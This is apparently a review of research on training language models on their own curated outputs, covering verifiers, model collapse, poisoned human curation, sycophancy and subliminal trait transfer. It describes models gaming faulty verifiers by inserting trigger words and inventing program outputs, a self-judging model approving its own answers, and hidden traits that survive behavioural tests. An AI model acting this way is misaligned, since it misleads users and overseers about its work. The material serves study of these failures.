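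Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems for which all eight solutions had failed. A model learns nothing from such problems under common versions of the method, which compare solutions with one another. This version made the failed solutions less probable, which left more probability for others, and coverage on harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. A refined version raised coverage on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems, and coverage on the other three benchmarks rose by at most 0.4 points. A model that fails 256 times may also have had some ability to begin with, since a model with a 0.1% chance per try will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time.

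Artificial tasks give researchers more control over what the base model can do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems that the base model failed even after many tries. Training with a plain right-or-wrong reward made no progress. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that with no successful sample, the training signal is zero and the weights don't change. This is again the limit set by the first model's outputs. But in *RL Grokking Recipe*, when training gave intermediate rewards first and required full correctness only later, the model made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded.

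New abilities may also depend on the skills a model already has. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned the component skills gained new combinations of them from reinforcement learning, and the trained version continued to outperform the original as the number of tries rose to 512. A model that had instead memorised the combined tasks needed only about 32 tries to match its trained version, so training had only made existing solutions more likely.

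Two papers from November 2026 continue the dispute. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of training on grade-school maths. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning errors from the model's internal activity, but the classifiers' accuracy did not improve during training. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model only learned to use its best existing reasoning more often. However, coverage rose here instead of falling, and a benchmark on which the base model already solves 94.5% of problems within 256 tries leaves little room to detect new abilities.

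Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the findings. They trained an image classifier on data where some handwritten digits were much rarer than others, then continued training it with right-or-wrong rewards. Coverage shrank, but not when the same reward training started from an untrained network. When they concentrated the rewards on rare digits, coverage first grew, then shrank as the classifier forgot the common ones.

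Language models behaved similarly. Training on mixed problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. This would explain why coverage can grow in unfamiliar domains, where a model has little to forget, and shrink in mathematics, where it is already strong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also attributes much of the disagreement to how well the base model already suits the task.

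On this evidence, a verifier reliably improves a model's first answer. It can also help the model solve new problems, but only if training includes problems at the edge of the model's ability. The usual methods also often leave the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. We would expect this from selection, which makes successful variants common at the expense of rare ones.

### Checking the steps

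A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts flawed reasoning that happens to reach it, and the next model learns the flaws along with the correct answers. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tested a stricter filter on a reasoning model with 4 billion weights. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems. The filter required a correct answer, recalculated the arithmetic with algebra software, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. In the first round, it discarded about a third of the solutions with correct answers.

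The table compares this filter with three alternatives. Repetition is Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps between different solutions to the same problem. After the first round, Self-BLEU was between 0.30 and 0.32 for all four.

| Solutions kept | Accuracy at start | Best accuracy | Accuracy after round 5 | Repetition after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% | 0.64 |
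| Those with the model's most common answer | 80.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 0.40 |
| Those with the correct answer | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.41 |
| Those with the correct answer and steps that passed | 80.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0.35 |

Checking the steps kept accuracy rising after the other filters had stopped helping. It also raised accuracy on harder problems outside the training set from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% when the filter checked only answers.

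The model trained on randomly selected solutions had far fewer of them than the one trained with the answer check, 7,473 compared with 46,836 in the first round, so the difference in their results may not be due only to how the solutions were selected. However, the step check beat the answer check with a third fewer solutions. Zhang also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of the model's reasoning. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning to finish within the limit, although the answer check would have rewarded that too. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on other models to know how general the result is.

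### Exact checks in mathematics

Zhang's filter catches only some errors, and a solution automatically passes its arithmetic check if it contains no arithmetic the software can read. Formal proofs allow a much stricter test. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a computer checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The acceptance rate for wrong proofs, ψ, is practically zero, which puts p* at 1. Even if a model fails almost every time, the few proofs that pass will be correct.

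Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people translated the problems into Lean. The problems were new, so AlphaProof couldn't have copied the proofs from its training data.

AlphaProof had learned partly from proofs that Lean accepted, but it also searched for up to three days on some of the problems, so its success doesn't show how much training on filtered output contributed. A verifier can help during search without further training. In the eigenvalue experiment, picking the best of 50 candidates tripled accuracy before anyone trained a second network. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the filtered proofs, then give both the same time to search.

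Once a theorem is in a formal library, later proofs can use it without any loss, however its proof was found. In the earlier formula for accumulated improvement, the fraction *f* that survives each handover is then 1, and the ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*) disappears. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and decide which theorems are worth proving.

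## When does curation make things worse?

Few tasks have a checker as exact as Lean. Developers usually have to use a less exact verifier, and a bad one can leave a model worse than it started. This has three main causes: the verifier's standards may change along with the model, the verifier may keep making the same mistake, or its criterion may suit a different population from the one the model serves.

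### Verifiers that depend on the model

Programmers have traditionally reviewed each other's code before adding it to a shared project. AI models now write much of that code and increasingly review it too. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studies what happens when the same model writes and reviews code, and later models train on the code that passes.

They start with a short proof. Suppose that, for a given task, a model writes program *x* with probability p(x) and accepts it with probability a(x). The accepted programs then have the distribution

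q(x) = p(x) · a(x) / E[a].

This is the replicator equation with acceptance as fitness. If the model is equally likely to accept everything it tends to write, a(x) equals E[a] and q(x) equals p(x), so the next model trains on the same mix of programs as it would with no filter. This is true even if the model rejects most of its programs, as long as the chance of rejection doesn't depend on their content.

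The proof does not show that a self-verifier will reach this state. To find out, the researchers took four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights and trained each on its own programs for five rounds, choosing 5,000 programs per round. They compared six ways of choosing:

- No filter.
- Compile: keep programs that Python can compile, which mainly tests their syntax.
- Quality: keep programs that are at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive.
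- Compile and quality together.
- Perplexity: keep the quarter of programs that the model itself finds most predictable.
- Self-grading: keep the quarter for which the model most strongly prefers the verdict "good" to "bad".

The table gives the share of problems solved on the first try, averaged over the three smaller models. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of Python problems with automatic tests.

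| Filter | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 27.2% | 45.6% |
| None | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Compile | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| Quality | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Perplexity | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| Self-grading | 11.6% | 6.5% |

The models lost most of their ability under every filter. With the combined filter, which Song and colleagues reported only for the smallest model, the score also ended below where it started. The scores don't show that external filters work better than self-grading, which came first on one test and last on the other, although the researchers conclude that a stable loop needs external verification. Small differences may be due to chance. When the researchers reversed 20% of the compile filter's decisions at random, one model kept 26% of its original HumanEval score, compared with 23% when the filter worked properly.

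By the fifth round, 33.4% of one model's unfiltered programs passed an execution check. Of the quarter that the model graded highest, 32.0% passed, so by this measure its grades were no better than a random choice. With the compile filter, 89.8% passed. However, a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. In a separate sample of 500 programs, taken after ten rounds with the compile filter, 89.4% passed if the researchers ignored missing libraries, but only 11.4% ran without any error.

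There is some evidence that the models also became less selective. Over five rounds, the share of programs passing the perplexity filter rose from about 17% to 24% in two models, but stayed at 24% in a third. Adding a small amount of outside data did not solve the problem. The model kept 18% of its original score with a filter and 5% fresh, verified programs, compared with 25% with the filter alone.

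In these experiments, a model's standards could change only as a side effect of learning to write code, but reinforcement learning can change them directly. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B, a language model from Cohere, on requests with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". In one version, the model used the same weights to write each answer and to judge whether it met each requirement, and the reward depended on how many requirements the model judged the answer to meet.

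Training can raise this reward by making the model write better answers or approve answers more often. The reward is the same either way, so nothing in the training favours better answers. The model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program marks by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to the model approving almost everything.

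The damage seems to have come from the judge sharing weights with the model being trained, rather than from the model's poor judgement. When a frozen copy of the original model did the judging instead, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. This judge was too weak to improve the model, but training could not make it more lenient.

Dash and colleagues partly repaired the version with shared weights. They trained the model on examples with known verdicts, added its own recent answers when repeated votes on them were clear enough, and penalised yes votes on answers that had failed overall. With eight votes per requirement, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This method requires labelled examples and many extra judgements, and the penalty has to be tuned, since a stronger one gave smaller gains. Using a separate, larger model as the verifier worked better.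 The score reached 84.2% with a 20-billion-weight verifier and 85.0% with a 120-billion-weight one, although those runs lasted 500 steps. This approach requires running a second model throughout training.

### Verifiers that repeat the same mistake

A verifier that training can't change may still make mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes matters more than their number. If it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, whereas accepting wrong answers at random favors no particular kind.

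In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, OLMo3-7B solved 16% of the problems and Qwen3-1.7B solved 21%.

| Verifier's error | OLMo3-7B after training | Qwen3-1.7B after training | Outcome |
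|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 87.4% | 82.2% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 93.0% | 85.2% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% | Collapse |

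Wrongly rejecting good answers mostly delays learning, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Wrongly accepting bad answers does more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones. If a curator rewards any answer that begins with "Certainly", whether or not the sum is right, then once a model begins every answer that way, all its answers earn the same reward. The variance in fitness is then zero, so by Fisher's theorem selection stops. The model keeps what it has already learned but doesn't improve any further.

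The word "python" did more damage because rewarding it also favored invented results. The models wrote a short program and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. The answer to the problem above is 79.637, but one model claimed to run its program and reported −33.054.

Egashira and colleagues then looked for features that predict the outcome. They trained OLMo3 about 60 separate times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They also measured whether, before training, answers with that phrase tended to be better or worse than other answers to the same question. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

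| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Answers with the phrase were | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Better | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Better | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Worse | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Worse | 89% |

Phrases that went with good answers spread and caused a plateau. Phrases that went with bad answers caused collapse if they were common at the start. One of these, "reason step by", led the model to repeat its instructions without answering. Bad-answer phrases that were rare at the start tended to die out before the verifier's mistake could spread them. A model that never produces the phrase is not harmed by the mistake, as with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that never wrote "python" during training.

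A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how the models will turn out. In one test, the researchers took a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept only those above it or only those below it. The verifier made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, probably because the remaining mistakes all pushed them in the same direction.

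One remedy is to use a correct verifier for some of the training steps. Models whose learning is only delayed don't need this, just more training. Using the correct verifier once every ten steps mostly prevented a plateau. Occasional use only slowed a collapse, but using it every second step prevented one. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier still accepted everything, so the correct one supplied nearly all the useful information. This makes the remedy expensive, because a developer who can afford a correct verifier for half the steps has much less reason to use a cheap one.

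Making the error less consistent also helps. When the verifier rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was close to normal. This suggests that developers could alternate between imperfect verifiers with different weaknesses, although Egashira and colleagues did not test that. They also used artificial errors in a single arithmetic task, whereas real verifiers probably have several faults at once.

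Another option is to ask the verifier easier questions. Dash and colleagues found that when a model with 20 billion weights gave one verdict on a whole response, it accepted 48% of good responses and 34% of bad ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that responses met and 28% of those they missed. This method requires more judgements, and it gives partial credit, so a model can earn some reward for a response that fails.

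### Errors that the loop's own measurements miss

Egashira and colleagues could see their models fail because they also had a perfect verifier. A developer with only the faulty verifier may not notice the failure.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a common way to save money, in which a small model answers every question and a larger one checks the answers. When the larger model rejects an answer, the user gets a replacement from a stronger model, and the small model later trains on the replacements.

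Suppose the small model is wrong 30% of the time and the verifier misses 40% of these errors. The verifier then catches errors in 18% of answers and misses them in 12%. If each round of training halves the first group and leaves the second unchanged, we get:

| Round | Answers with a caught error | Answers with a missed error | Missed errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% | 40% |
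| 1 | 9% | 12% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 12% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 12% | 96% |

Everything the verifier measures improves. Rejections fall from 18% to below 1%, and costs fall with them, but users still receive a wrong answer 12% of the time. The errors the verifier misses become a larger share of the total here without increasing in number, because training removes the others, much as an insecticide leaves resistant insects behind.

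The problem is worse if the next model also trains on the accepted answers, as it does in most curated loops, because it then learns to copy the errors the verifier missed. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, users initially received wrong answers 33% of the time. This fell to 25% when the model trained only on corrections and to 30% when it also trained on accepted answers. The rate fell in both cases because learning to avoid caught errors also removed some of the missed ones. With a perfect verifier, it fell to zero.

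The researchers also ran the loop with real models on grade-school maths problems. In every round, the verifier marked about 3% of the answers users received as wrong, but the true share ranged from 14% to 32%. It rose mainly because training on the corrections made the small model worse, not because of the process in the table. This single run therefore shows that a loop can get worse while its own measurements stay about the same, but it doesn't show that missed errors build up as the theory predicts.

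A stronger verifier misses fewer errors but costs more. On hard competition problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of errors missed from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, though only 39% were wrong, so the expensive model had to answer nearly half the questions itself.

An easier way to detect the problem is to check a random sample of answers against an independent source. If 14% of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about 14 errors instead of the three expected from the verifier's figure. Such audits are much less useful for correcting the model. In the simulation, auditing 40% of the items lowered the final error only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks fell outside the verifier's blind spot.

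### References that cover only part of the population

Curation can also remove useful data even when the verifier applies its own standard accurately. Suppose a children's hospital has too few scans to train a model, so it generates synthetic ones and keeps those that most resemble its own records. It will discard realistic scans of elderly patients along with the faulty ones. This is harmless if the model serves only that hospital, but not if it is meant for everyone.

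Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analysed this case for institutions that can't pool their data, such as hospitals and banks. They showed that keeping old data no longer prevents collapse. Without a filter, accumulated data keeps most of its variance, because the losses shrink quickly as the pool grows. A filter that keeps outputs near a fixed target changes the calculation. Each new batch has less variance than the pool by some fraction ψ, and the *i*-th batch makes up about 1/*i* of the pool, so the pool loses about ψ/*i* of its variance each time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and after *t* generations the variance is roughly proportional to

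t^(−ψ).

For example, suppose outputs follow a bell curve and the filter keeps the quarter closest to the average. The selected outputs have about 3% of the original variance, so ψ is about 0.97. The whole pool's variance falls to about 10% after ten generations and 1% after a hundred, even though the developer never deletes anything.

The researchers then tested three filters on image generators. They divided real pictures very unevenly among ten parties for use as reference sets. In each of ten rounds, they selected a quarter of the generated pictures, added them to a growing pool and trained on a sample from it. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance from real pictures, where lower is better. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a set of photographs of animals and vehicles.

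| How they selected pictures | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the centre of a cluster | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average real picture | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the real pictures' covariance | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Shared reference | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Scores from all parties | 71 | 65 | 69 |

Two of the three ordinary filters did worse than random selection on the varied photographs. All three did better than random on faces, probably because faces are so similar that even an unrepresentative sample captures their main features. With the real pictures divided evenly, the filters also helped on varied photographs. The same filter can therefore help or harm, depending on its reference data.

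The last two rows show the remedies that Qiao and colleagues propose. In one, a central server builds a shared reference by sending out a rough guess at the overall distribution. Each party moves the guess part of the way toward its own data and returns it, and the server averages the results and repeats. The parties never exchange their original records. In the other, every party scores each synthetic picture through a similar exchange, and the final selection balances their scores.

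Each method took less than a minute to select from 200,000 pictures, not counting the time to send data between the parties. The second method gave better results, but the parties must repeat the exchange whenever the synthetic pictures change. The institutions also have to cooperate, and they need further protection if they want a formal guarantee of privacy. If most of the institutions serve similar populations, or some contribute false data, the shared reference will be biased too.

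### Curators who want the model to fail

Some curators may deliberately choose bad outputs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) considered a company that hires people to pose as users of a rival's model and steer it away from what real users want.

We can estimate how many such people it would take. Suppose honest users are ten times as likely to pick a good answer as a bad one, attackers have the opposite preference, and a fraction *m* of the picks come from attackers. When users choose between one good and one bad answer, the bad one wins with probability

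(1 − m)/11 + 10m/11 = (1 + 9m)/11.

This exceeds one half only if *m* does, so attackers need a majority to reverse selection, though a smaller group can still slow it. The advantage of good answers is multiplied by 1 − 2*m*, so an attacker share of 30% reduces it by 60%.

Showing users more candidates makes an attack easier. When users pick from a very large number of candidates, attackers have the same power as the minority in the earlier example of curators who disagree, and they can keep a bad answer in circulation by making about 9% of the picks.

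Attackers can also concentrate on one subject. Suppose real users make 10,000 picks, of which 100 concern drug doses. An attacker who adds 150 picks about doses makes 1.5% of all picks but 60% of those on doses. Wei and Zhang designed attacks for companies with limited budgets, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changes a model. An attacker can use these estimates to find where a few picks will have the most effect.

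To guard against dishonest picks, a developer can limit the number of picks per account, verify who the users are, or discard picks that disagree with most others. Verification costs money and reduces users' privacy. Discarding unusual picks also removes those of honest users with minority tastes, because their picks may look exactly like dishonest ones. Adding real data weakens the effect of dishonest picks, but it weakens honest curation just as much.

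### Two models that feed each other

Even honest curation with the right criterion can do harm when models train on each other's outputs. Many developers train on text from the same web, so what one model's users choose to post can end up in another model's training data. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang, Wei and Zhang analyzed two models in this position and found that more human curation of one model can lower alignment, meaning how well outputs match what users want.

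The effect of curation depends on self-influence and cross-influence. Self-influence is the effect that curating a model has on its own later output. Cross-influence is the effect that passes through the other model's training data. The two influences can work against each other if the models' users want different things.

Suppose we rate answers from 0 to 10 for technical detail. Model A serves specialists, who want 10, and model B serves beginners, who want 0. In each round, curation moves each model 10% of the way toward its users' preference, and training on the other model's output moves it 10% of the way toward the other model. Changing the strength of curation changes the levels of detail at which the models settle.

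| Strength of curation | A's level of detail | B's level of detail | A's distance from its users | B's distance from its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 10% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| A 40%, B 10% | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| A 40%, B 40% | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When model A's developer curates more heavily, A moves 2.2 points closer to what its users want. But model B learns from A's more technical answers and moves 1.1 points further from what its own users want. If B has more than twice as many users as A, users are worse off on average. This happens even though every curator is honest, and A's developer sees only improvement.

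The harm can also return to the model that received the extra curation. If B's curators favour long answers, B may turn the detail it copied from A into padding, which A then picks up when it trains on B's output.

B's developer can respond by curating more too. In the last row, this reduces B's distance from its users from 4.4 points to 1.7, but increases A's distance from its own users from 1.1 points to 1.7. Both models are still closer to their users than in the first row, but B's developer has to do extra curation because of a problem that A's developer created. Alternatively, each developer could exclude the other model's output, but that requires a reliable way to identify it and discards any useful information in it.

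### What a verifier needs

First, a verifier must be independent, meaning that training the model doesn't change the verifier's verdicts. A program's tests and a frozen copy of the model both meet this condition. The frozen copy is still a poor choice because it probably accepts the same kinds of mistakes it makes. In experiments by Dash and colleagues, using a frozen copy prevented collapse but produced no improvement.

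The verifier's errors should therefore also be unrelated to the generator's. When developers combine verifiers, the verifiers' errors should be unrelated to each other too. Suppose two verifiers each miss 40% of errors, and the developer rejects any answer that either rejects. Together they miss only 16% of errors if their blind spots are unrelated, but still 40% if their blind spots are identical. Rajput and colleagues simulated four verifiers with separate blind spots, which lowered the final error from 25% to 14%. However, each answer needed four checks, and a correct answer had four chances of being wrongly rejected.

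The third requirement is coverage: a filter has to test the qualities that matter, and do so across the whole population. The compile filter was independent of the model, but it tested little more than syntax. The hospital's filter might identify a realistic scan of a child perfectly but be unable to judge scans of other patients. Combining several verifiers won't help if they all leave out the same things.

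An AI reviewer can stand in for a better external one if their verdicts are close enough. Song and colleagues proved a limit on the difference this makes. If the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε, and the external reviewer would accept at least a fraction *z* of the model's output, then at most a fraction

ε/z

of the resulting training data differs. With ε = 0.05 and *z* = 0.5, that is 10%. If the model deteriorates until the external reviewer would accept only a tenth of its output, the limit rises to 50%, although the AI reviewer is as accurate as before.

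A verifier can also miss a larger share of errors as the model improves. Rajput and colleagues used the same verifier to check maths answers from models of different sizes. It missed 12% of the errors from a model with half a billion weights, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, whose mistakes were more convincing. A developer who tests a verifier only once, on an early model, may therefore greatly underestimate how much it will miss later.

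## Do values improve under curation as capabilities do?

We use "values" to mean a language model's stable dispositions, which are what it tends to favour, refuse and say across many conversations. This definition doesn't require us to decide whether the model cares about anything. A model that gives in to a user's wrong answer in 40% of conversations is more sycophantic than one that does so in 5%, as long as the difference remains when someone rewords the questions.

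Tests of this kind can show that a disposition has changed, but not that it has improved. When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions regardless of anyone's opinion. No comparable check determines how often a model should refuse risky requests, because fewer refusals could mean more help, more harm or both. Judging improvement therefore requires a standard, and the main candidates are user approval, stated principles and considered judgement.

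### What would count as better values?

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a chatbot whether this is a good idea. The chatbot could congratulate the user and suggest a theme for the opening night, or it could ask how much the user can afford to lose.

If answers are selected for user approval, the congratulations may well be selected. Users show approval by clicking, sharing or coming back, but their approval mostly reflects how an answer strikes them as they read it, before they know how things will turn out.

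A developer could instead write down principles, such as "be honest" and "respect people's choices", and have people or a model judge answers against them. Anyone can then criticise the list or apply it to new cases. However, principles can conflict, as these two might, and the judge has to interpret them, so curation rewards whatever the judge takes them to mean.

Considered judgement is what people would endorse if they had the relevant facts, time to think and a chance to hear objections. In the restaurant example, we might ask the user again a year later. Considered judgement comes closest to what most people mean by better values, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and people may still disagree.

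A loop can improve by one standard while getting worse by another. When Falahati and colleagues curated a small model's answers for helpfulness alone, the answers became less safe. If we judge a loop only by the standard its curators used, a good result may show only that selection worked. A claim that values improved is stronger if they also improved by a separate standard.

### Selecting one trait moves others

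In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, argue that reinforcement learning similarly changes traits in language models that it doesn't target. By the Price equation, selection changes the average of any trait by the trait's covariance with relative fitness, whether or not the curator considers that trait.

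For example, suppose a model answers arithmetic questions with four options, and each question comes with a hint from the user. The model follows the hint half the time and otherwise guesses, which makes it right 25% of the time. Training keeps only the correct answers. If a fraction *h* of the hints are right, the share of kept answers that followed the hint is

0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5 × 0.25) = h / (h + 0.25).

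Rewarding only correct answers also changes the share of selected answers that follow hints. When hints are right 75% of the time, selection raises this share from 50% to 75%. When they are right 25% of the time, it stays at 50%, and when they are right 10% of the time, it falls to 29%. Following hints therefore spreads whenever they are more reliable than the model's own guesses.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In each of 100 training updates, the model answered 16 new questions eight times each and earned a reward only for correct answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave it 512 other questions with wrong hints and checked how much its answers changed when the hint did. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10%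 or 25% of the time, or absent, wrong hints had almost no effect.

The researchers then tested how well the Price equation accounted for these changes. They took answers from the model before each update, divided each answer's probability after the update by its probability before, and calculated the covariance between that ratio and the trait. The sum of these covariances over the whole run differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.033. A change of 1 would take a model from always ignoring wrong hints to always following them.

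In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of the internal activity of a 2-billion-weight model while it learned to solve grade-school maths problems. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the same text always produced the same activity there. The estimated and measured changes in the features had a correlation of 0.98. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker, mostly within the first five updates.

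The close match is less surprising than it looks, because the Price equation is true by definition and the calculation uses the model from both before and after each update. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation explains a change that has already happened and does not forecast the next one. To forecast a change, a developer could start from a trait's initial correlation with reward, which showed the direction in which the trait usually changed but not by how much.

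The arithmetic experiment also fits the idea of hitchhiking only loosely, because following a reliable hint helps a model answer correctly, while a fox's floppy ears did nothing to make it tame. The model learned a policy that worked during training and kept using it when the hints were wrong. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. They did not test this, and a developer would first have to know which trait to look for.

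When a model is rewarded for approval, agreeing with the user can directly raise its reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people, and models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because the update made the model flatter users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy.

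### Traits that filters can't see

A model may acquire an unwanted trait even if a developer knows about the trait and removes every example of it from the training data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about cats. After training, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before. In the best-known case, which used owls and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers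 naming owls rose from 12% to more than 60%.

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model, starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. The same weights affect how a model continues numbers and which animal it names, so a student that copies the teacher's numbers can also pick up its choice of animal. A student with different weights may learn only the numbers. What a model learns from text therefore depends partly on its own weights.

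Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of that addition. When they passed on a love of wolves through Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. In their tests, the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they removed the standard instruction that had come before every training example, with the share reaching only 12.9% at rank 32.

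Developers who change all of a model's weights may therefore have less to fear from subliminal learning than the first results suggested. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the strong results on its models depended on LoRA.

Other experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) tested ordinary text paraphrased by a teacher with a favourite animal. Two AI judges and a keyword filter checked the paraphrases, but two of the five preferences still passed strongly to the student and two passed weakly. The fifth did not pass. No people checked the paraphrases, so some differences in meaning may have gone unnoticed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can also change related traits in the student, in clusters that appeared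 across several models. Testing the student only for the teacher's own trait would miss these changes.

### What happens over many generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden liking for owls weakened over ten generations of models. Such a trait would be a bigger problem if it grew as it passed down. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples until it mentioned an owl in every test answer, then passed the trait on through filtered number sequences, starting each generation from a fresh copy of the original model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

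After the first generation, the trait lost about a tenth of its strength at each step. This figure comes from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the teacher's output passed the filter unusually often. In a chain where nearly all of the teacher's output failed the filter, the trait disappeared.

When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that precedes each conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed the change. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the original, then added it to the original's activity as it wrote. The original, also without the instruction, then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. A model can therefore pass a behavioural test while keeping a disposition that a different prompt would bring out.

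In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits that were visible in the training text, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. They then trained each successive model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points at the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

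| What each model learned from | Starting weights in each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor's answers to users | Original model | Trait held steady or decayed |
| Documents its predecessor wrote | Original model | Trait held steady or decayed; 12 of 270 runs amplified it |
| A preference for its predecessor's answers | Original model | Little or no amplification |
| A preference for its predecessor's answers | Previous model | Trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme |

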